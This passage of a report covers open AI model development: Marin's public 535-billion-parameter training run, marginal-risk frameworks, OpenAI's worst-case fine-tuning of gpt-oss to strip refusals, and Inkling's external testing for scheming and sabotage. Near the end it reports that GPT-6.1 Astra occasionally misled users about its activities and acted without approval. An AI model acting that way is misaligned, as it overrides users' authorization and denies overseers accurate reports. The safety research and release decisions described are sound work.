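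Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. They fell in 10 of the 20 comparisons within model families whose developers publish the weights but not the full data and code, and in one of the four within fully open families. Four comparisons are too few to prove much, but the fully open models also had a much higher average score, 16.1 out of 24 compared with 5.2 for the others.

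| Family | Scores out of 24, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 (fully open) | 17, 15 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |

BLOOM scored 14 and Pythia 17. Ai2's total was the same for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, although it gained credit for describing its web crawling, the mix of subjects in its data and its hardware. It lost credit on the computing used in the final run, who provided that computing and which other models Ai2 depended on. None of the 41 entries, including those from fully open developers, fully reported how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model.

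The first Llama paper broke down its data by named source, and later ones did not. Islam and Zaman had no evidence about motives, so they could not say whether the lawsuits were the reason. They also judged all the documents as they stood in 2026, which gave older models more time to accumulate documentation. A developer that kept its methods but didn't say so would lose points. They used GPT-5.6 to draft the scores and then each checked all of them, but the second reader could see the first one's answers.

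Their remedy takes little effort compared with storing checkpoints. With each release, developers would state which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed. A company could still disclose less, but readers could tell a deliberate omission from an unchanged method.

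## Marin, a large model trained in public view

Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, publishes its plans, code and results while the work is going on, and keeps failed experiments on record. Ai2, by contrast, published most of the record of Olmo 3 after training had ended. In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters in public. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), this was the largest open and live training run in history. Open Athena, which employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, is a non-profit that tries to bring the abilities of leading AI companies to academic research.

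The Chinese technology news site Huxiu points out in *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) that BigScience had already shown BLOOM's training live in 2022. Marin goes further by publishing the reasons for its decisions, usually before its researchers know whether those decisions were right. *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) described it as an "open lab" that would share the whole scientific process behind a model.

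### From a prediction to a public result

Marin organizes its experiments on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Marin's guidelines for contributors describe five steps:

1. Someone opens an issue, a numbered public discussion page. It describes the change they want to test, the size of the models, how they will measure the outcome, and what they expect to happen.
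2. A contributor writes the experiment as code and proposes adding it to the project. They also run a tiny version as a check and estimate what the full experiment will cost.
3. A reviewer looks at the code, the result of the tiny version and the estimated cost.
4. If the reviewer approves, the full experiment runs, and anyone can follow it on live charts linked from the issue.
5. The contributors post their results and analysis on the same page, under the original prediction.

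The guidelines are written for human developers, but Marin eventually wants an AI agent to enforce them.

One small experiment concerned the embedding, the table a model uses to turn each token into a list of numbers. Marin had been training it with Hyperball, a method that limits how large a set of weights can grow. This looked fine until the team raised the embedding's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that at the original rate, the largest spike in the gradient, which is used to calculate those adjustments, was about 6 times the median. At 1.2 times that rate it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times about 700. The team stopped using Hyperball for the embedding. It had found this serious fault with a test model that needed about a 300,000th of the computing that the 535-billion-parameter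 model would.

Experiments with less useful results stay on record too. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to its issue and charts and gives a short conclusion. One experiment compared many passes over high-quality text with fewer passes over lower-quality text, and its conclusion was "There's no data like more data." Another tested a way of picking out good documents that seemed to work better than two alternatives, but a note describes it as a loose end that the team should pursue. Researchers rarely include loose ends in a paper, but a newcomer looking for a project could start with one.

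Some predictions are easier to prove wrong than others. The guidelines' example, "optimizer A will be faster", is true if A is faster by any amount. Contributors also update the issue as they work, so a reader may have to check its edit history to find the original prediction. A forecast of a specific number is a much better test, and Marin began making such forecasts for its large runs after some painful experience.

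### A run that went wrong in public

While training its first model, Marin added datasets as they became available. It chose a training schedule that let the team keep the learning rate high for as long as it liked, and it saw not having to plan the later phases in advance as an advantage. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says that this 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

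It worked less well for the next model, which had 32 billion parameters. Marin's one full-time employee had to look after a long run on processors that the provider could take back at any time. When the number of processors changed, the team also had to change the amount of text in each training step. According to Marin's retrospective, training went roughly as expected for about 70,000 steps, but with many more sudden jumps in the loss than before.

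The team eventually added QK norm, which stops certain numbers from growing too large in a model's attention mechanism, the part that determines how much each earlier word affects the prediction of the next one. Other developers already used it, but Marin's trials with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly without it. In its public log, the team admitted it had been "too proud, too foolish to try" QK norm. The team added it to the partly trained model instead of starting again. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the jumps stopped and the model was back on course within about 10 billion tokens.

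Two more mistakes appeared in the final phase, when developers lower the learning rate and switch to better data. An old copy of a mathematics dataset contained test material, which would have made the model look better at mathematics than it was. A faulty method for shuffling the data also caused a shift in the loss. Marin cleaned the data, replaced the shuffling method and ran the phase again. Google reported that the finished model outperformed Olmo 2 32B, previously the best fully open model of its kind.

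Marin published the weights under a permissive licence, with links to the logs and the retrospective. Another small team can use this record to avoid the same problems, though a developer who published only the weights and a table of scores would have looked more competent. The smooth trials are probably the most useful part, because they show that a short test of a larger model can miss a fault that appears only after tens of thousands of steps.

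### Forecasting the loss

Marin can forecast a large model's loss because loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that training loss follows a power law as developers increase the model's size, the amount of data or the computing. In its simplest form,

L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C is the number of operations used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, so they can extend it to a model they have not trained yet.

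Suppose, with invented numbers, that small models reach a loss of 3.00 with 10¹⁹ operations, 2.70 with 10²⁰ and 2.43 with 10²¹. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by 10 per cent, so a model trained with 10²³ operations should reach about 1.97. If its loss is 2.10 instead, there is probably a problem with the data, the code or the assumption that the trend continues.

If the team publishes its forecast of 1.97 before training starts, the run tests whether the team understands its method. A team that waits until the end can leave out that it expected a better model. Preregistering a forecast for each stage also lets the team see early on if the model is falling behind.

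Marin's early forecasts were accurate. Those from its Delphi models, a set trained with up to 10²³ operations, were within 0.2 per cent for models 300 times larger than the ones used to make them. In spring 2026 Marin trained a model with 129 billion parameters. Liang (2026) gave the forecast loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, and Hall says the actual loss was within 1 per cent of that, or about 0.02.

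| Model | Active parameters per token | Operations used in training | Difference from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, largest forecast | All | About 10²³ | Within 0.2 per cent |
| 129 billion parameters | 16 billion | About 10²³ | Within 1 per cent |
| Snowball, 67 billion parameters | 2 billion | About 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1 per cent |
| 535 billion parameters | 23 billion | About 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Unclear |

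A 1 per cent error in forecasting loss matters because loss falls slowly as computing increases. In the invented example, a team would need about 25 per cent more computing to lower the loss by 1 per cent, and about 5 per cent more to lower it by 0.2 per cent. A forecast that is off by 1 per cent could therefore mean wasting a fifth of the computing. That forecast is still useful for a run that costs millions of dollars, and the Delphi result is considerably more accurate.

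An accurate loss forecast is also a poor guide to what people will be able to do with the model. Huxiu notes that skill at coding, mathematics or tool use depends heavily on the data and later training. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much they help someone break into a computer network.

### Preparing the 535-billion-parameter model

Marin received 768 Nvidia GB200 processors on 15 July 2026, several weeks early, through a gift of computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The project aimed to train the best model it could by December. Dial, who led the design, set aside about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 as a reserve.

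The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has 384 small networks, called experts, which together hold most of the model's parameters. The model sends each token to eight of them, and two more experts process every token. It therefore uses about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token.

The team first trained four smaller versions, ranging from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, which Huxiu says used about 1 per cent as much computing as the final run. The team used them to make the forecast and to learn what a healthy run looked like. In some of them, the gradient grew during the first 40 per cent of training and then shrank as the learning rate fell, so the team would know not to stop the large model if its gradient did the same.

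The preparatory runs also exposed a problem that could have ruined the model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing by a total, Z. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores can drift upwards until the computer can no longer handle them accurately. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1 4B* describes a common remedy, which is to add a penalty to the loss:

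α(log Z)².

The penalty is zero when Z is 1 and grows as Z moves away from 1. The constant α sets its strength, and Marin used 0.0001 for the large model. Without the penalty, the loss rose sharply when the team trained small models for unusually long.

Dial was most worried about faults that nobody had thought to look for, so the team used the new processors as much as possible before the launch and read many charts by hand. The team found that, in about one run in ten, a calculation involving the model's output layer failed about once every 10,000 steps. A short test would usually have missed this, but the full run had about 390,000 steps, so the fault could have occurred around 40 times.

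The team also used experiments to choose the training data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team collected 152 open datasets and sorted the documents into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups and used their benchmark scores to decide how often to train the large model on each group.

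### August to November 2026

Training began in August, and anyone could follow it on a dashboard of charts and in a GitHub issue. The issue also contained the design, the data and the forecast. Liang's announcement got more than 800,000 views on X within days, and Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, praised the project for defending openness.

Marin also published plans for what it would do if the hardware failed, the processors worked less efficiently than expected or the run fell behind. If a serious problem came up in the first quarter of training, the team might train on less text and adjust the data and learning rate to fit. This is easier early on because the learning rate falls steadily towards a planned end, and most of that schedule is still ahead. The plans show that a team can publish in advance the conditions under which it will change a training run.

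The team did not need to rescue the run. In early September, Hall described it as "almost boringly well" behaved. Processors failed, but the system recovered by itself, and Marin had not set up a way to wake staff at night. By then the project had ten full-time employees.

The team made several changes during training. At first, each passage was about 4,000 tokens long, because longer passages had caused trouble in earlier tests. Each expert can handle only so many tokens at once, and any surplus skips it. When the team lengthened the passages from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens in those tests, the share of tokens skipped rose from about 7 per cent to about 40 per cent. Each training step covered 46.1 million tokens, or about 11,000 short passages but only about 700 long ones. Fewer passages provide less variety, so too many tokens need the same experts.

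A new method of sending tokens to experts reduced the share of tokens skipped to about 3 per cent for short passages. During the run, the team replaced that method with another, changed the data mixture twice, and lengthened the passages to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens. Pretraining ended on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena had expected it to end on 1 December.

### How much computing the run needed

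Outsiders can check the reported size of the run with a standard estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

For each token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For this run, that gives

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴.

Huxiu reported 2.7 × 10²⁴, about 9 per cent more. The token count may explain part of the gap, since Liang's announcement said 18.75 trillion, which would raise the estimate to 2.6 × 10²⁴. The formula also omits some of the computation in attention. The formula works equally well for the 129-billion-parameter model, which had 16 billion active parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The estimate for that model is 9.6 × 10²², and Dial gives about 10²³.

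If the large model had used all its parameters for every token, it would have needed about 23 times as much computation. The difference matters for regulation because some laws use the amount of training computation to decide which models face extra duties.

### Did the forecast come true?

Marin had forecast the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. It is unclear how the final score compares with the forecast. Dial published a chart of the training loss on 9 November, but the chart alone can't show whether the forecast was accurate, because training loss depends on the text used for training, and the team changed the mixture during the run. The logs are public, so outsiders can check them instead of relying on an announcement from Open Athena.

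Even a good score would be hard to interpret. Open Athena called the forecast a "lower bound on performance" because the team would keep improving the model as it trained. If the model beats the forecast, the scaling law may have been right, or the improvements may have made up for an error in it. Only a worse score would clearly show that something had gone wrong. Marin could have made the test more informative by publishing a new forecast before each change.

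The forecast was also a long extrapolation, from runs that Open Athena said were 300 times smaller. That figure presumably refers to computing, since the largest of the four small models had about a nineteenth as many parameters as the large one. Delphi's forecasts extrapolated equally far, but the Delphi models used all their parameters for every token. Mixtures of experts can fail in additional ways as they grow, for instance if the experts receive uneven amounts of work.

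Marin chose a design it expected to be predictable. Dial reasoned that researchers could still use a slightly weaker model, while a failed run would be a serious loss. An accurate forecast would therefore show that Marin understands this kind of model well, but it would be weaker evidence about a company trying something new.

### Snowball, published as version 0.1

On 29 October, a week before the large run ended, Marin released Snowball v0.1. It has 67 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them per token, and had trained on 10 trillion tokens. The version number marks it as an early release. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) says that everything needed to reproduce the model was already public on GitHub and Discord, and promises a full technical report in November. It is unclear whether the report came out on time.

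Snowball was the first Marin model to receive serious post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The team made more than 100 versions and published a map of how they were related. Fourteen of those versions led to the released model. Most versions got worse on some tests, even when they improved overall. Companies rarely show this part of the work, so the map may be more useful to other developers than Snowball itself.

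Marin estimated that Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. It considered Snowball about as good as gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released in 2025. Across all the tests, Snowball's average rank was 8.13 and that of gpt-oss was 8.93, where lower is better. But average ranks had to differ by at least 4.14 to be statistically significant, so the comparison can't show whether one model is better or the two are equally good.

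Releasing Snowball probably added little risk, because it was so far behind that anyone looking for a model to misuse could already download a better one. A weaker model with a complete history can still be more useful to researchers than a stronger one without it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

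Marin publishes its recipe but does not republish the datasets. Its software downloads them from their original publishers, so if someone withdraws a document, Marin's next download leaves it out. Held acknowledges that exact reproduction becomes impossible once a source has changed. The compromise is reasonable because it gives people some control over their work after Marin has used it.

### Who helped

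Feuer wrote that Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. That was 17 months after Marin opened to the public. Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, used a training method that made Snowball better at working in a computer terminal. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany trained it to correct its mistakes. Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, helped with the software for reinforcement learning and developed a version for coding.

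These are real contributions, but they came late and from specialists. Most also concerned post-training, where a researcher can improve a finished base model without owning hundreds of processors. Outsiders can object to a pretraining plan, but few can afford to test an alternative at a useful size. Dial's account of the faults found before the large run is mainly about staff using the machines heavily and reading charts, so it gives little support to the idea that many outsiders will find the bugs.

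Marin has received much more help from work that other groups had already published. Most of its data came from a few large collections by Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and a European project, and it built its post-training software on two open-source programs. For Marin to benefit, those groups only had to publish what they had made, not work in public while making it.

Open development may mostly benefit people who never contribute. Few groups could repeat a run with 768 processors, but many train smaller mixture-of-experts models and could use what Marin learned about skipped tokens or unstable gradients. Students can also see why experienced developers rejected an idea, which they couldn't learn from a finished model. There is little evidence of these benefits so far, because readers rarely leave a record of using the work and the large run ended only in November.

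### No documented safety review

Marin's guidelines tell reviewers to check an experiment's code, trial output and cost. They do not mention checking whether the resulting model could help someone cause harm, and they set no separate review for publishing weights. Open Athena's announcement of the large run says that Marin provides weights and training checkpoints, but describes no safety tests before their release. Marin may run such tests without mentioning them in these documents, in which case it is leaving an important decision out of an otherwise unusually complete record.

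The omission probably mattered little for Snowball. It matters more for a model that was trained on data for coding and acting as an agent, and that Open Athena hopes will approach the frontier. The argument that better models are already available weakens as Marin catches up. Other developers have tested open-weight models for misuse before releasing them, so Marin would not have to invent a procedure.

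It is too late to filter dangerous biology out of the large model's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with theirs. Marin's data software would be a natural place to add such a filter for later models, since it already sorts documents by topic and removes those that contain answers to benchmarks. It finds those answers by matching strings of 13 words, which will miss a paraphrase, so a filter for hazardous knowledge would have to be more sophisticated.

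### What rivals learn, and when the team can pause

Open development gives competitors the same information as everyone else. Hall reports that the recipe for the 129-billion-parameter model was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory and 3.6 times in practice. Marin published the recipe, though Conjecture would have kept a discovery like that secret. A company with far more processors can use it without publishing anything in return.

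The leading developers probably have better methods already, and Marin's design consists largely of published techniques. A company somewhat behind them could still save months by using Marin's work. People worried about concentrated power might welcome such a competitor, so this help can count for or against open development.

Working in public also makes it harder to pause before disclosing something. If a small change turns out to make a model much better at finding software flaws, anyone can read the result as soon as the team does, and the plan and code even earlier. Marin could move a worrying experiment to a private channel, but doing so halfway through would show readers which work is sensitive. Marin would need to decide before starting which kinds of experiment to keep private.

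This problem is much smaller for weights, because Marin can show the loss, code and discussion live while keeping the weights on its own machines, then publish checkpoints later. It also had extra time for the large model, since pretraining ended almost four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced.

Marin already publishes a number for how well its model should predict text. It could make a pause credible in the same way, by opening an issue before training that names the tests for misuse, the scores that would delay publication and the people who would decide. OpenAI set no such threshold for GPT-2.

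## gpt-oss and Inkling, tested before their weights were published

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with public weights since GPT-2. Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released Inkling in July 2026. Both companies tested their models for misuse before publishing the weights and explained how they had used the results, whereas Marin's documents describe no such tests. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, each company trained its own model further to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. Each also considered whether publishing the weights would add much to what people could already do.

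### Measuring what a release adds

To measure a model's marginal risk, researchers have to compare it with web search, closed models and whatever else people can already use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for doing this and tries them on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
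|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or governments | Mostly individuals, targeting people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have used automated tools for years | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Several layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software spreads freely |
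| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | People can tune open models to depict a particular person, and have caused documented harm |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | The balance between attack and defence won't change dramatically | People will keep misusing models that are already public |

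They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws but considerable for the images, so the framework can count against open models as well as for them.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a Stanford HAI article by the same researchers, gives an example of the problem with leaving out a comparison. In October 2023, researchers at MIT studied what an open model could tell someone who wanted to make a biological weapon, and essentially recommended a ban on publishing weights, without checking how much of this information was already on the internet. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model were significantly better at finding the information than people with only the internet.

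Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies could still be right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it. Some of Kapoor's co-authors build open models, including Percy Liang of Marin and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, so they have an interest in asking critics for more evidence. But a developer claiming that its release is harmless has to go through the same steps.

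The framework does not settle whether a developer should publish, because it has no way of weighing the risks against the benefits. It also can't cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, and its conclusions can go out of date quickly. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption became much harder to make after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

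### Many small increases

The framework's main weakness appears when developers compare each release only with the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers agree to publish a model only if it adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk from the models people can already download. If each release adds a fraction g, then

risk after n releases = starting risk × (1 + g)ⁿ.

When g is 0.1, the risk is 2.6 times as high after 10 releases and 6.7 times as high after 20, even though every developer kept to the agreement.

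*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes this problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight release with the previous one a "slippery slope".

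Competition can make this worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if developers also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks already let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

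Still, comparing a model with the latest ones shows its developer what would change if it kept the model private. A comparison with 2023 might show that the total risk is alarming, but not that this developer could reduce it by waiting. Developers therefore need both comparisons. They also need a limit on total risk, set in advance, above which they would not publish even if a competitor already had. One company could do little by observing such a limit alone, so the limit would have to come from governments or an agreement among most developers.

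### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss twice

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would publish the weights of a language model in the coming months. On 10 June he wrote on X that it would arrive later in the summer rather than in June, because OpenAI's researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. On 11 July, with the release planned for the following week, he postponed it again and gave no new date. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

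Only the July postponement was about safety, and it lasted about three weeks. OpenAI had kept the full GPT-2, a far less capable model, private for nine months. But by 2025 people could already download several strong models from Chinese developers, so waiting would have prevented less harm.

OpenAI published its worst-case study on the day it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers of open models usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but that a determined attacker would modify that version. They considered an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

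OpenAI first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. The model soon refused almost none of them, and its general abilities did not decline. OpenAI then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on 264 hacking puzzles. OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third danger its rules cover, because the model was not close to being good at it.

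They used o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open Chinese models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) for comparison. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

| | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The most capable overall, though on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss |
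| Cybersecurity | Worse on every test | Not compared |

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from mistakes that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network probably could not do so without being noticed.

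OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not significantly advance it, and said this contributed to the decision to publish. It had not given the Chinese models it used for comparison the same hostile training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk more convincing.

A downloadable model is more dangerous than o3 even if it has the same abilities, because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's services, so the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks. It mainly shows that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's own danger threshold. The margin in biology may have been thin, since OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

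Wallace and colleagues accepted the objection about small increases. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single large improvement. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. OpenAI had halved some of the biology data before training, but this made no clear difference to the model's scores, so OpenAI could not rely on such light filtering to keep small models below High.

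### An outside review with limits

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize its method before releasing gpt-oss. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, read an early draft and the results of a trial on another model, o4-mini. It then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. For example, it asked OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a better score there could have changed the rating of gpt-oss. OpenAI created new training data, but the model still fell short of the experts.

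OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, plus one that OpenAI had partly addressed, on clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Because these stayed private, outsiders could check little more than they could with GPT-2, for which OpenAI named no threshold.

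The review was also narrow: OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of the thresholds, but said that its conclusions had not changed. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but it was not fully independent because it needed OpenAI's permission to publish.

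*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The gpt-oss weights had already been public for months, so academic reviewers could improve the method only for later models.

### Inkling and its four outside testers

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and accepts text, images and sound. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines released the model on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built part of the final training data with other open models, including Kimi K2.5.

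Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three sets of internal tests of Inkling. The first measured what the model knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered harmful requests more generally, including some where the model could use tools. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Inkling's results on all three were similar to those of other open models.

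Four outside organizations also had early access.

| Organization | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Whether the model broke the company's rules for its behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about suicide or eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model could tell that it was being tested |

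The testing of Inkling covered more than METR's review of gpt-oss, because the testers examined the model itself and looked at everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. But Thinking Machines chose the testers and the topics they covered, as OpenAI did for GPT-2.

The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find out how much harm Inkling could do. According to the model card, it used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what would be possible without safeguards. These tests matter more for the decision to publish the weights than Inkling's resistance to hostile requests, because anyone with the weights can remove that resistance, even though Inkling did better on a test of it than five other open models.

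Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was not likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The benchmark scores make this plausible for hacking, since GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both already public, did better on all three coding tests in the model card. The comparison offers less support for sound, where the only other model with scores is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is closed. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, might make harmful abilities easier to use. The model card includes no figure for how much extra risk would have been material.

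### "The most open option the evidence supports"

Thinking Machines proposed a general rule for later models, which is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step and use what it learns to decide on the next. Between keeping a model private and publishing the weights, it suggested three ways to give people access:

- **Monitored access.** People use the model through a programming interface, and the company watches for misuse.
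- **Hosted fine-tuning.** Customers train their own versions on the company's computers, so they never receive the weights.
- **Vetted defenders.** The company checks who people are and gives access to those who protect computer systems or do similar work.

Hosted fine-tuning is probably the most informative of these for a developer that plans to publish the weights. Hundreds of customers will train the model for purposes nobody at the company imagined, whereas a worst-case study covers only what a small team thought to try. The developer can see what the customers did and stop if it finds something alarming. But a careful attacker would wait for the weights, so a trial period without alarming results is only weak evidence of safety. Thinking Machines also has a commercial reason to like this option, because its main product, Tinker, is a hosted fine-tuning service.

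*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends partial access before full release, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. Thinking Machines skipped this step with Inkling, releasing the weights on the same day the model became available on Tinker, because it thought its tests already supported full release. It was a little more gradual with Inkling-Small, which it previewed that day and said it would publish after testing. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (Thinking Machines, 2026) gives the release date as 30 July, 15 days after the preview.

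Thinking Machines wrote that each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it, which leaves open what counts as support. The rule could mean publishing unless a test finds a danger, or publishing only after tests have given good reason to think the model is safe. The wording suggests the second, stricter meaning. The Inkling decision met a lower standard, because it relied on evidence that the model was about as risky as others, which might themselves be too risky. The company also can't adjust access after the last stage, when it publishes the weights.

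A slow staged release also has a drawback, because people who build defences need to work with capable models, and what they learn loses value if attackers get an equally good model first. Thinking Machines therefore said the stages would have to be fast.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model occasionally misled users about its activities or acted without approval (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*). This concern was about what the model did without being asked, whereas the tests of gpt-oss had concentrated on what people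 might do with it.

Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on one test of staying within the scope users had authorized and another of reporting what it had done. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as an improvement in staying within scope, so the new model had lost some of that progress.

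OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra at any time, which normally weakens the case for delaying release. It had done this with another closed model in April 2025, when it replaced an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

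But a company that withdraws an agent can't undo what the agent has already done. If a model deletes files without permission and then says it didn't, the user may not find out until much later. Users also lost little by waiting, because they still had GPT-6 Astra. Under the simple test for waiting, both facts favour delay, even for a hosted model.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation. OpenAI then released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

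Tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is stronger evidence that tests can affect a release than anything from gpt-oss or Inkling. The decision also shows that comparing a model with its predecessor can give developers a reason for caution. That comparison detects when a model has become worse, but it would miss a slow decline if each version were only slightly worse than the last.

### What a few weeks of testing can find

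In three weeks, a developer that already has the tests and the computers can remove a model's refusals, train it on dangerous subjects and compare its scores with those of other models. Creating a good new test in that time is much harder. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations for bringing out more of the model's abilities, but only two of its six for additional tests. METR did not say whether time was the reason, but the 14-day limit probably made adding tests harder.

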